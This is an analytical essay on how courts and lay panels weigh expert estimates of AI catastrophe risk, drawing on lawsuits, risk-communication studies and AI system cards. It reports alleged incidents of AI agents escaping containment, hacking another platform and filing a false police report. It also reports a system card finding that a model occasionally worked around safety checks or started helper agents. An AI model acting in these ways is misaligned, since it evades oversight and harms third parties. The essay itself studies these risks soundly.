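Parts of such an opinion can be tested, however. An expert can measure how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, or how much the model helps a beginner plan an attack. The step from those results to mass death is untested. The Supreme Court described its questions as flexible, so the lack of an error rate doesn't automatically exclude an opinion, and much depends on the judge.

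### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. One of his experts was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell altogether. In its motion, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on his four opinions in March 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

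| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and transformative | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Allowed |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Rests on his say-so and an anonymous news article | Allowed |
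| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

Russell had not assessed OpenAI's own safety practices, but the judge thought his testimony could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments. She accepted his long experience and his evidence of huge private investment as a sufficient basis for his opinion about incentives.

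The dispute was about probabilities of human extinction that Russell had cited in support of the excluded opinion, which itself contains no number. Local News Matters reported the arguments at a hearing that March. OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which works out to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

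They also confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, which hurt their case. Experts may build on other people's work, but the judge wrote that an expert cannot be a mere "conduit" for hearsay. She added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value insofar as it relied on unsupported probabilities.

In the same order, the judge was more accepting of another uncertain number. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. Nobody can check this against the true share or find out how often such estimates are wrong. But the judge found that Wazzan had adequately explained how he reached his figure, and said the issue was not whether she agreed with it. An expert who derived a probability of catastrophe step by step and personally defended it would therefore have a better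 chance than Russell did of being allowed to present it.

The lawyers returned to the subject on April 30, during the trial, over a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who had prepared the slide, argued that the judge had barred only numerical likelihoods (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her written reasons partly support this reading because they concern second-hand probabilities, but the order excludes the whole opinion. She rejected his argument and barred Russell from discussing catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about a charitable trust, not AI safety.

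Molo objected that a company claiming to care about AI safety was keeping jurors from hearing about the danger. "We all could die because of AI," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge found it just as ironic that Musk was building the same technology. She also said this was not a trial on AI safety, though a federal court might one day hold one.

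OpenAI's position was awkward, because Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same dispute, accused the company of a double standard. The criticism is fair, but it gives no scientific support to a figure of 1% to 3% a year.

The ruling required Russell, the scientist, to avoid the subject of extinction, but jurors still heard about it from Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Musk testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when he explained why he had helped to found OpenAI. Russell told jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also described a winner-take-all race to build human-level AI. eWeek's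 *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* adds that he mentioned cyberattacks and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding as her own (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors could have agreed on this whatever they thought about the risk from AI, so the case does not show how they weighed that risk.

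In a hearing about whether to deploy a model, the likelihood of catastrophe would be the central question, so a judge would struggle to exclude testimony about it as a distraction. The judge would also have less reason to exclude it for causing fear, because evidence isn't unfair merely because it is alarming. The objection to borrowed probabilities would still apply, and excluding testimony on that ground could distort what the panel hears. Suppose one expert says 0.01% and has a detailed calculation, while another says 20% to express general uncertainty about a new technology. Admitting the calculation and excluding the 20% would tip the panel towards approval, just as replacing the pessimist would, even though the excluded expert might be right that nobody can calculate the risk.

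### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Russell also testified in the 2026 San Francisco criminal trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, an organizer of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On February 22, 2025, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters, and Kaufmyn sat in front of it with others. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused.

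Her lawyer planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported the plan as the trial began, before the judge had decided whether to allow it. The defence team had also tried to make Altman testify, but the court quashed the subpoena.

In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must prove, among other things, that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that she reasonably believed her act was needed to prevent the harm. Before the trial, Kaufmyn had told reporters that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). Jurors who accepted that claim could still doubt that the risk qualified as an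 emergency under the law, or that chaining one office door would help prevent extinction.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the judge let jurors consider a necessity defence. The Israeli news report *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (ynet, 2026) states that the jury was not convinced that the fear justified breaking the law. That suggests the defence made the argument in some form, but it doesn't establish that the judge instructed jurors on necessity. The District Attorney's announcement mentions neither necessity nor the dangers of AI.

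Jurors apparently heard something about those dangers. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Kaufmyn as saying she was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony we had" from Russell. As an AI scientist, Russell could not have helped jurors decide who had chained a door, so he presumably testified about either the risk or the reasonableness of her fear. It is unclear whether he discussed extinction or gave any probability.

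The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, which included trespassing and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said that the judge later dismissed the count of interfering with a business on free speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail and was due to serve seven. If the judge did not allow the necessity defence, the jurors had no legal reason to weigh the risk. If he did, they could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still convicted her because she had lawful ways to protest, including from the sidewalk.

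### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

The trial that Gonzalez Rogers said might happen one day could begin in a California state court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

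Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with alleged past harm. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover this. It also alleges unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint then moves to biological weapons, AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, and the death of everyone on Earth.

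The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words to connect the incidents to the larger dangers. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say that science and independent experts support these warnings.

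This evidence could avoid the hearsay problem that Russell's probabilities faced. Courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, so the plaintiffs may be able to use Amodei's 25% against Anthropic without an expert who adopts it. Admissibility would not make the number accurate, however. Amodei did not define "really, really badly", and his estimate, like those in Russell's report, has no known error rate.

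In a document for its share offering, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover. Companies have a strong legal reason to list even remote dangers in such documents, because investors may sue over undisclosed risks. The warning is therefore useful evidence of how large the harm could be, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

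The legal claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
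- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A court could rule on the hacking claim from evidence about past incidents, without estimating the chance of extinction. Justifying a halt to all new models on that evidence alone would be much harder.

A judge would almost certainly decide the case, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Unfair Competition Law gives no right to a jury trial. The judge might still seek the views of an advisory jury, as Gonzalez Rogers did. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13. Florida had separately asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was also pending.

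### The black hole that might have eaten the Earth

Before a judge considers any evidence about catastrophe, the plaintiffs must show they have a right to sue. The nonprofits say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. People who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, failed at this stage.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii because they feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that could swallow the planet. They argued that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the United States to study the environmental effects first, because it had contributed $531 million to a project that cost more than $5 billion (Legal Planet, *Can NEPA save the world?*). That September, the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed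 the claim against the federal agencies in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). The American share was less than 10% of the cost, too little to bring the collider under the act.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* reports that Wagner had failed to show a "credible threat of harm", and that the American government did not control the collider. This was the closest the litigation came to the scientific question, but the judges were deciding whether Wagner could sue, not how large the risk was. According to Physics World, a Swiss suit failed because the laboratory, CERN, has immunity under its treaties with France and Switzerland.

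The law professor Eric Johnson thought courts should be able to deal with such cases. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asked how a judge who cannot follow the physics should handle a request to stop an experiment that might destroy the Earth. Weighing costs and benefits would rule out almost any such experiment, and almost any AI model that might cause extinction. Choosing between the experts is no easier, because the people who understand the collider best tend to have careers that depend on such experiments.

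Johnson proposed that courts judge the safety argument from the outside. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well established or keeps changing, whether the people who checked the argument had a stake in the answer, and whether the organization's culture makes mistakes likely. These questions help a court estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) later defended this kind of qualitative reasoning, arguing that ordinary risk assessment works badly for such experiments. He also warned that people can protect an experiment from challenge by choosing how to frame the question of risk.

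Lay people could use most of Johnson's questions, which overlap with Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests and independence. But the answers would not give them a probability. Almost every large project has insiders who want it to continue, so a court that treated self-interest as sufficient grounds for an injunction could stop nearly anything. The court would still have to decide how much doubt justifies an injunction.

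The collider was also an easier case because physicists could point to a natural experiment. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth has survived. AI developers have no comparable evidence. A judge in an AI case would also hear very different testimony from insiders. CERN's physicists insisted that their machine was safe, whereas several of the executives in the 2026 lawsuit have said that their technology might be disastrous.

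## Which ways of stating a small probability improve understanding?

When a judge or organizer lets an expert give a probability, the expert still has to choose how to state it. The middle expert in the invented hearing could fairly describe the same estimate as "1%", "1 in 100" or "very unlikely", but panellists may react differently to each.

A better format could help a panellist understand the number, so that she can repeat it correctly and knows that 1% is 100 times as much as 0.01%. It could also help her judge the risk in proportion to the number, or it could change her decision. One of these effects doesn't guarantee another. Someone who can recite "1%" may still weigh it as if it were 4%. Someone who understands two figures may approve the model on either of them because both are below her threshold, so an unchanged vote doesn't prove that a format failed.

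Few studies measure whether lay people can tell different probabilities apart, which is what a panel needs most. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 466 findings on how lay people respond to health probabilities. Of these, 282 concerned how large a probability seemed or how much it worried people, and only 14 concerned whether people could distinguish between probabilities. A format that makes a risk seem larger is an improvement only if people were underestimating it. Their companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, covers understanding and recall, where most of the evidence was weak or insufficient.

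### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, officially defines phrases such as "very unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some participants had no guidance, and some could open the official table of definitions at any time. Others saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table below combines the first two groups.

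| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the typical participant read "very unlikely" and "unlikely" as the same probability. Access to the official table hardly helped. Of the people who had it, 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that fitted the official one, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't. Printing the numbers in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

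*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported the same result in a much larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers helped. For the most extreme phrases, numbers doubled the share of correct readings, according to Fordham University. But even with numbers, only 40% of people gave answers that matched the official meanings. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some participants' own views about the climate may have affected their answers.

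In a hearing about a rare catastrophe, this kind of misreading would lead people to overestimate the danger. A panellist who takes "very unlikely" to mean 17%, let alone 33%, will refuse a model when the threshold is 2%. In medical research, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten trials in *Words or numbers?* and also found that people systematically overestimated the risk of side effects when leaflets described it in words.

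Official vocabularies can also conflict. A 1% risk is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but a side effect with a 1% chance is "common" on the European Commission's scale for medicines. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers everything below 33%, so all three experts in the invented hearing could use the word honestly. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) proposes redrawing the official ranges to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, this raised agreement from 26% to around 40%. That may suit climate forecasts, but it would make "very unlikely" even broader, and an AI panel has to distinguish between much smaller probabilities.

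Former jurors also misjudged risk when they heard it described without a number. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019), 155 former jurors heard a recording of an expert assessing how likely a defendant was to be violent again. Those who heard only that he was a "medium risk", or only what treatment and supervision he needed, severely overestimated the likelihood. Those who heard a percentage stayed much closer to the expert's estimate, but their decisions about sentencing and release were no different from the other jurors'.

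### Percentages, fractions and "1 in X"

If the experts do give numbers, they can write them in several ways.

| Percentage | "1 in X" | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 2,000 |

In the middle column, a larger number means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards. The format also makes risks feel larger. People tend to see "1 in 12" as a bigger risk than "10 in 120", although they are equal. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, and three found no significant effect. When they combined their results with earlier ones, for a total of 1,131 people, they found a moderate effect of 0.42 standard deviations. A typical person who saw "1 in 12" would rate the risk higher than about 66% of the people who saw "10 in 120".

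The cause of the 1-in-X format effect is still uncertain. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) found that people could picture a 1-in-X ratio more easily, but that the effect was no larger for COVID-19 than for an obscure disease.

People seem to perceive a risk as equally large whether it is stated as a percentage or as a rate out of 100 or 1,000. Rates are easier to calculate with when they share a denominator, and the right-hand column of the table also avoids decimals, which people find harder to remember. A panel should be most wary of mixed formats. If the optimist says "1 in 10,000" and the pessimist says "20%", the "1 in" format may make the optimist's risk feel larger, so the two estimates seem slightly closer than they are.

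When a risk is stated as a number "out of 10,000", listeners also need to know what the 10,000 refers to. A doctor can mean 10,000 patients, but nobody has released 10,000 AI models like the one discussed at the hearing. An expert who uses this format should explain that the figure expresses a degree of belief, because a panellist could easily mistake it for a count.

### People who are easy to imagine

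The wording of a probability can bring particular cases to mind. Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, proposed that people give an unlikely event more weight when they can easily imagine examples of it. They gave mock jurors written murder cases in which the defendant claimed that his DNA matched by coincidence, and varied how the expert described the chance of such a match. Jurors took the claim more seriously when the description made it easy to imagine other people who would match, and some of the variations that affected them were logically irrelevant.

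Suppose that one person in a million shares the DNA profile in a criminal case. An expert could tell jurors that the defendant would have a 0.0001% chance of matching if he were innocent, or that about five people in a city of five million would match. The second wording suggests about four other suspects, while the first doesn't bring anyone to mind. In an experiment by Koehler that Times Higher Education describes, 56% of mock jurors who heard the defendant's own chance of matching by coincidence thought he was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA. Only 10% thought so among those who heard frequencies that drew attention to other people who might match. The two versions differed in both the format of the number and the people it referred to, so the experiment can't show that frequencies alone make jurors more sceptical. Psychologists still dispute whether such results occur because people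 imagine examples.

In an AI hearing, the examples would be catastrophes. A pessimist could say, "If 10,000 companies released a model like this, one of them would cause a disaster." An optimist could state the same probability as 0.01%, which gives the panel no example to picture. If Koehler and Macchi are right, the pessimist's version would carry more weight. The two wordings are equally correct, so it is sensible to give the panel both.

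Experts can also describe the same risk by its good outcome or its bad one. A 1% chance of catastrophe is a 99% chance of no catastrophe, and Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that this choice of wording affects what people intend to do. People are more willing to accept a treatment if they hear that 90% of patients avoid side effects than if they hear that 10% suffer them. Here too, the remedy is to state both outcomes, for example by saying that 100 out of 10,000 cases end in catastrophe and 9,900 do not.

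### Comparisons with other risks

Few people have any feeling for whether 0.01% is a lot. Comparing it with a familiar risk might help. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and compared the risk with others, such as death in a car crash. They concluded that a passing mention of another risk is not enough, because people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people seem to need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk.

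Research on health risks is less encouraging. Ancker and colleagues report that adding the chances of other events for comparison generally didn't change how large a risk seemed. This is consistent with the chemical-plant research, because a comparison could help people tell two risks apart without changing how large the risks seem on average. But only two of the health findings were about whether people could tell risks apart, and they conflicted.

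A fair comparison for catastrophic AI risk is also hard to find. Suppose each resident of a city of a million people has a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. About 10,000 of them will then die in crashes, one or a few at a time, over many decades. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills the whole city gives each resident the same chance of dying, but either everyone dies or no one does. Drivers also choose their risk, so a panellist who accepts the risk of driving has not necessarily accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe.

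A better comparison would be the chance, over the same five years as the experts' estimates, of another disaster that could kill many people at once, such as a dam failure above a city. But putting the two numbers side by side can make the AI estimate look as well supported as the dam estimate. Engineers can draw on records of many dam failures, while an AI expert's 1% is a judgement with no such record behind it.

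Comparisons with games of chance avoid most of these problems. A 20% risk is slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die. A 1% risk lies between the chances of getting six and seven heads in a row, and a 0.01% risk is a little less than the chance of 13 heads in a row. These comparisons are exact and favour neither side, but coins may not evoke the feelings of risk that Kunreuther and colleagues thought people needed. With other comparisons, each side will look for one that suits it. A developer would mention driving and an opponent would mention flying, and both might quote correct figures.

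### One year or thirty

The length of time matters as much as the format. If a harm has probability *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For an annual risk of 0.1% over 30 years, that is

1 − 0.999^30 = 0.030, or about 3%.

In the invented hearing, the yearly figure is below the 2% threshold and the 30-year figure is above it, although both describe the same danger. In the seat-belt study mentioned earlier, few people said they would buckle up when given the risk of a single trip, but more said they would when given the risk over a lifetime of driving. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) uses the term "broad bracketing" for presenting a risk over a longer period.

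Stating the risk over 30 years instead of one gets people's attention, but it can mislead them if the benefit is still stated for one year. Suppose the model brings $1 billion of benefit every year and a catastrophe would cost $49 billion. Over one year, the risk is 0.1%, and the panel should approve the model if the risk is below 1/50, or 2%. Over 30 years, the risk is about 3%, but the benefit is $30 billion, which raises the threshold to 30/79, or 38%. The panel should approve in both cases. It would refuse only if it compared the 30-year risk with the one-year threshold.

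The formula also assumes that each year is a fresh draw. That is reasonable for car trips and much less so for a model, because a model that survives its first year may simply not have the flaw that people feared. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that causes a catastrophe with probability 10% each year, and that otherwise it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, as before. Over 30 years it is

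0.01 × (1 − 0.9^30) = 0.0096, or about 1%,

only a third of what the formula gives. An expert who multiplies up a yearly risk should therefore say whether the danger comes from repeated bad luck or from one hidden fact about the model.

Experts should give panellists a risk estimate for the whole period a decision covers, such as a five-year estimate for a five-year permit. When Batastini's team asked former jurors about a longer or vaguer period than the expert had covered, the jurors greatly overestimated the risk whichever format they had heard, according to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*.

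### Pictures, and where they stop working

An icon array is a grid of small figures or squares in which the coloured ones represent the people harmed and the rest represent those who escape harm. Showing both groups seems to affect how large a risk looks. Ancker and colleagues found that, compared with a number, a full grid makes a risk look smaller, while a picture of only the coloured icons makes it look larger. Showing four victims without the other 96 people therefore reliably exaggerates a 4% risk. Adding a full grid to a figure such as "4 in 100" made no difference to how large the risk seemed in most of the ten findings on this.

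Icons can help people tell risks apart. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants rated the probability that a patient had breast cancer or hypertension after a test result. With icons, the average ratings were 3.89 for breast cancer and 5.20 for hypertension; with written frequencies, they were 4.39 and 4.86. The difference was reliable only among people who saw icons, who also found the information easier to understand. But *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* reports that people's existing beliefs influenced their estimates, particularly when the data came as icons. Icons may therefore not correct a panellist who is already convinced that AI is dangerous or harmless.

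Grids quickly become impractical as risks get smaller. One coloured square in 100 shows a 1% risk well, but a 0.01% risk needs 10,000 squares. If each square is 5 millimetres wide, that grid measures half a metre on each side. At the same scale, a one-in-a-million risk would need a grid five metres on each side, and its single coloured square would be too small to see from the back of a room.

A risk ladder makes small probabilities easier to show by giving each tenfold change the same amount of space. On a ladder that runs from one in a million to certainty, the experts' estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 20% are about 33%, 67% and 88% of the way up. All three are easy to see and tell apart, but a 1% risk looks high. If the ladder started at one in 10,000 instead, 1% would be halfway up and 0.01% would be at the bottom, so the choice of range can make the same risk look larger or smaller.

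Experiments partly support this concern. Ancker and colleagues report that people consistently judged risks to be larger and worried more when they saw them on such a ladder than when they read "1 in X". The ladders also showed other risks for comparison, so those comparisons may have caused the effect rather than the ladder itself. In the few studies that checked, pictures were no better than numbers at helping people notice differences between probabilities.

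Pictures did not help the former jurors in Batastini's experiment either. Some of those who heard a percentage also received a bar chart and a medical example to explain the base rate, but they perceived the risk the same way as those who heard only the percentage. Every version with numbers already mentioned how often people in general commit violence, so there may have been little left to explain. With only about 26 people hearing each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, it tested experienced jurors directly, and it gives an organizer little reason to spend much on graphics. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* finds too little evidence to support these more elaborate displays.

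### Ranges

An expert may want to give a range instead of one number but fear that admitting uncertainty will make the panel trust her less. The health research reviewed by Ancker and colleagues offers little evidence that it would. Only five findings dealt with trust, too few for a firm conclusion. In one, a wide range made an estimate less credible but a narrow one did not, and other findings showed no difference. The evidence on perceived risk is also mixed. In five of 12 findings, a range made people see the risk as larger or worry about it more, and the rest showed no effect.

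Health researchers' ranges usually come from samples of patients and are fairly narrow. An AI expert might give a hundredfold range, such as "between 0.1% and 10%", and the panel would probably notice its width. In Budescu's 2009 experiment, when the printed range for "very unlikely" was narrower, the range of values participants thought the authors could have meant shrank from 20 percentage points to 12.

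A wide range can also mislead a panellist if the expert doesn't give a best estimate with it. A panellist who takes the middle of "between 0.1% and 10%" gets about 5%, which is above the 2% threshold, and would refuse the model. But the expert may have meant that her best estimate was 1%, which is below the threshold, and that it could be ten times too high or too low. She can prevent this misunderstanding by stating her best estimate with the range, and by saying how sure she is that the true risk lies inside it. Her average estimate may still be higher than 1%, because the possibility of 10% raises the average more than the possibility of 0.1% lowers it, so she should also say whether her best estimate is an average.

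### Saying what a number means

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, may explain why so many format changes have little effect. It holds that people store both the exact details of information and its basic meaning, or "gist", and often base their decisions on the gist. A panellist may remember "0.01%" perfectly and still vote based on "it could happen". *Trial by Numbers* (Helm, Hans and Reyna, 2017) applies the theory to jurors, who must work out what numerical evidence means before they can use it. The practical advice is to state both the number and what it means.

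Labels such as "normal" or "positive" strengthened people's reactions to medical test results, in whichever direction the label pointed, and may have helped them distinguish between risks. In a more demanding test, 430 people in 90 mock juries watched an armed robbery trial that involved complicated DNA evidence. Experts explained the evidence to some of the juries with examples and pictures designed to convey its gist, but those jurors understood it no better than the others. Jurors' skill with numbers and scientific reasoning mattered more than how the experts explained the evidence.

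The advice is also harder to follow in an AI hearing than in a clinic. An expert who says "this risk is low" is telling the panel how much risk to tolerate, which is the panel's decision, even though the phrase seems only to explain what the number means. The expert can explain the number without doing that by saying "this risk is 100 times the other expert's estimate" or "if 100 models each carried this risk, we would expect one catastrophe", provided the expert adds that the 100 models are imaginary.

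Even accurate descriptions can push people towards a verdict. The pessimist could compare a 20% risk to rolling a six on a die or to playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Both have a one-in-six chance, slightly below 20%. The roulette comparison also reminds the panel that the stakes are lethal, which is relevant, but it could frighten some panellists into ignoring the probability.

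## How should AI evaluation results be put to a lay panel?

Experts base their estimates of the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe partly on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, run before or after its release. Developers publish the results in system cards when they release new models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess all of its models together. Both kinds of document contain scores, ratings and verdicts, but a panellist would still have to estimate a probability from them.

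### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block risky requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card contains four kinds of finding.

| Kind of finding | Example | What it leaves open |
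|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable | Whether a plan that scores well would work in a laboratory |
| Behaviour | In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, it worked around safety checks or started helper agents without them | Whether it would do so when more was at stake |
| Expert judgement | Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third found it very weak | Which of them was right |
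| Conclusion | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | What probability "low" means |

None of these is a probability of catastrophe. To turn the virology scores into one, an expert would need to know how many people want to build such a weapon, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would improve their chances, and how often the result would be a disaster. The card has evidence about the safeguards and the model's help. But no test of a model can show how many people want to build such a weapon, so the expert must get that number from another source, which the panel should ask about.

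The experts' ratings also need to be presented carefully, because an average can hide disagreement. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, a 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. The dissenting chemist gave a 0, and the three experts' ratings average 2, which none of them gave.

The conclusions are hard to use because they are expressed in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In the card for the previous model, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that gave the risk as "low" when the rating in the detailed section was "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the error.

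Labels from different companies may not describe the same thing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra gives the main points in a short numbered list, which would suit a panel much better than 200 pages. It rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's label describes what the model can do, while Anthropic's describes the risk that remains once protections are in place. A panellist who didn't know this might conclude that Astra is far more dangerous than a model whose risk is "low".

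The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, calls Anthropic's risk ratings "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He agrees that the newer model has not crossed the company's upper threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. Lay people can ask for that score too, since a developer who names it before the test can't easily change it afterwards.

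### How much a clean record proves

Some tests repeat the same kind of trial many times, and a witness may report that the model never failed. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

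| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

A witness who says "a thousand trials and no failures" should add that the failure rate could still be three in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate means 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

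The trials also have to be independent. In one of the hacking tests in Anthropic's card, the model tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser 250 times, with five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, and succeeded 245 times. If a weaker model had failed all 250 times, the upper bound on its success rate would seem to be 1.2%. But if the five attempts at each crash always turned out alike, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 6%.

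A bigger problem is that attackers keep trying new requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random. So 1,000 ordinary requests without a failure are weak evidence about the request a determined attacker will find. Most failures are also not catastrophes, so a bound of 0.3% per request can't be compared directly with the invented hearing's 2% threshold for a catastrophe within five years.

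### What a passed test changes

Other tests give a single verdict on whether a model has some dangerous ability. How much a pass should reassure the panel depends on the test's false-negative rate, which is how often models that have the ability pass anyway.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could give real help with a biological weapon. The test misses 30% of the models that have this ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability and 30 of them pass. Of the 900 that don't, 810 pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passes has the ability is therefore 30 in 840, or 3.6%.

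| False-negative rate | Chance that a model that passed has the ability |
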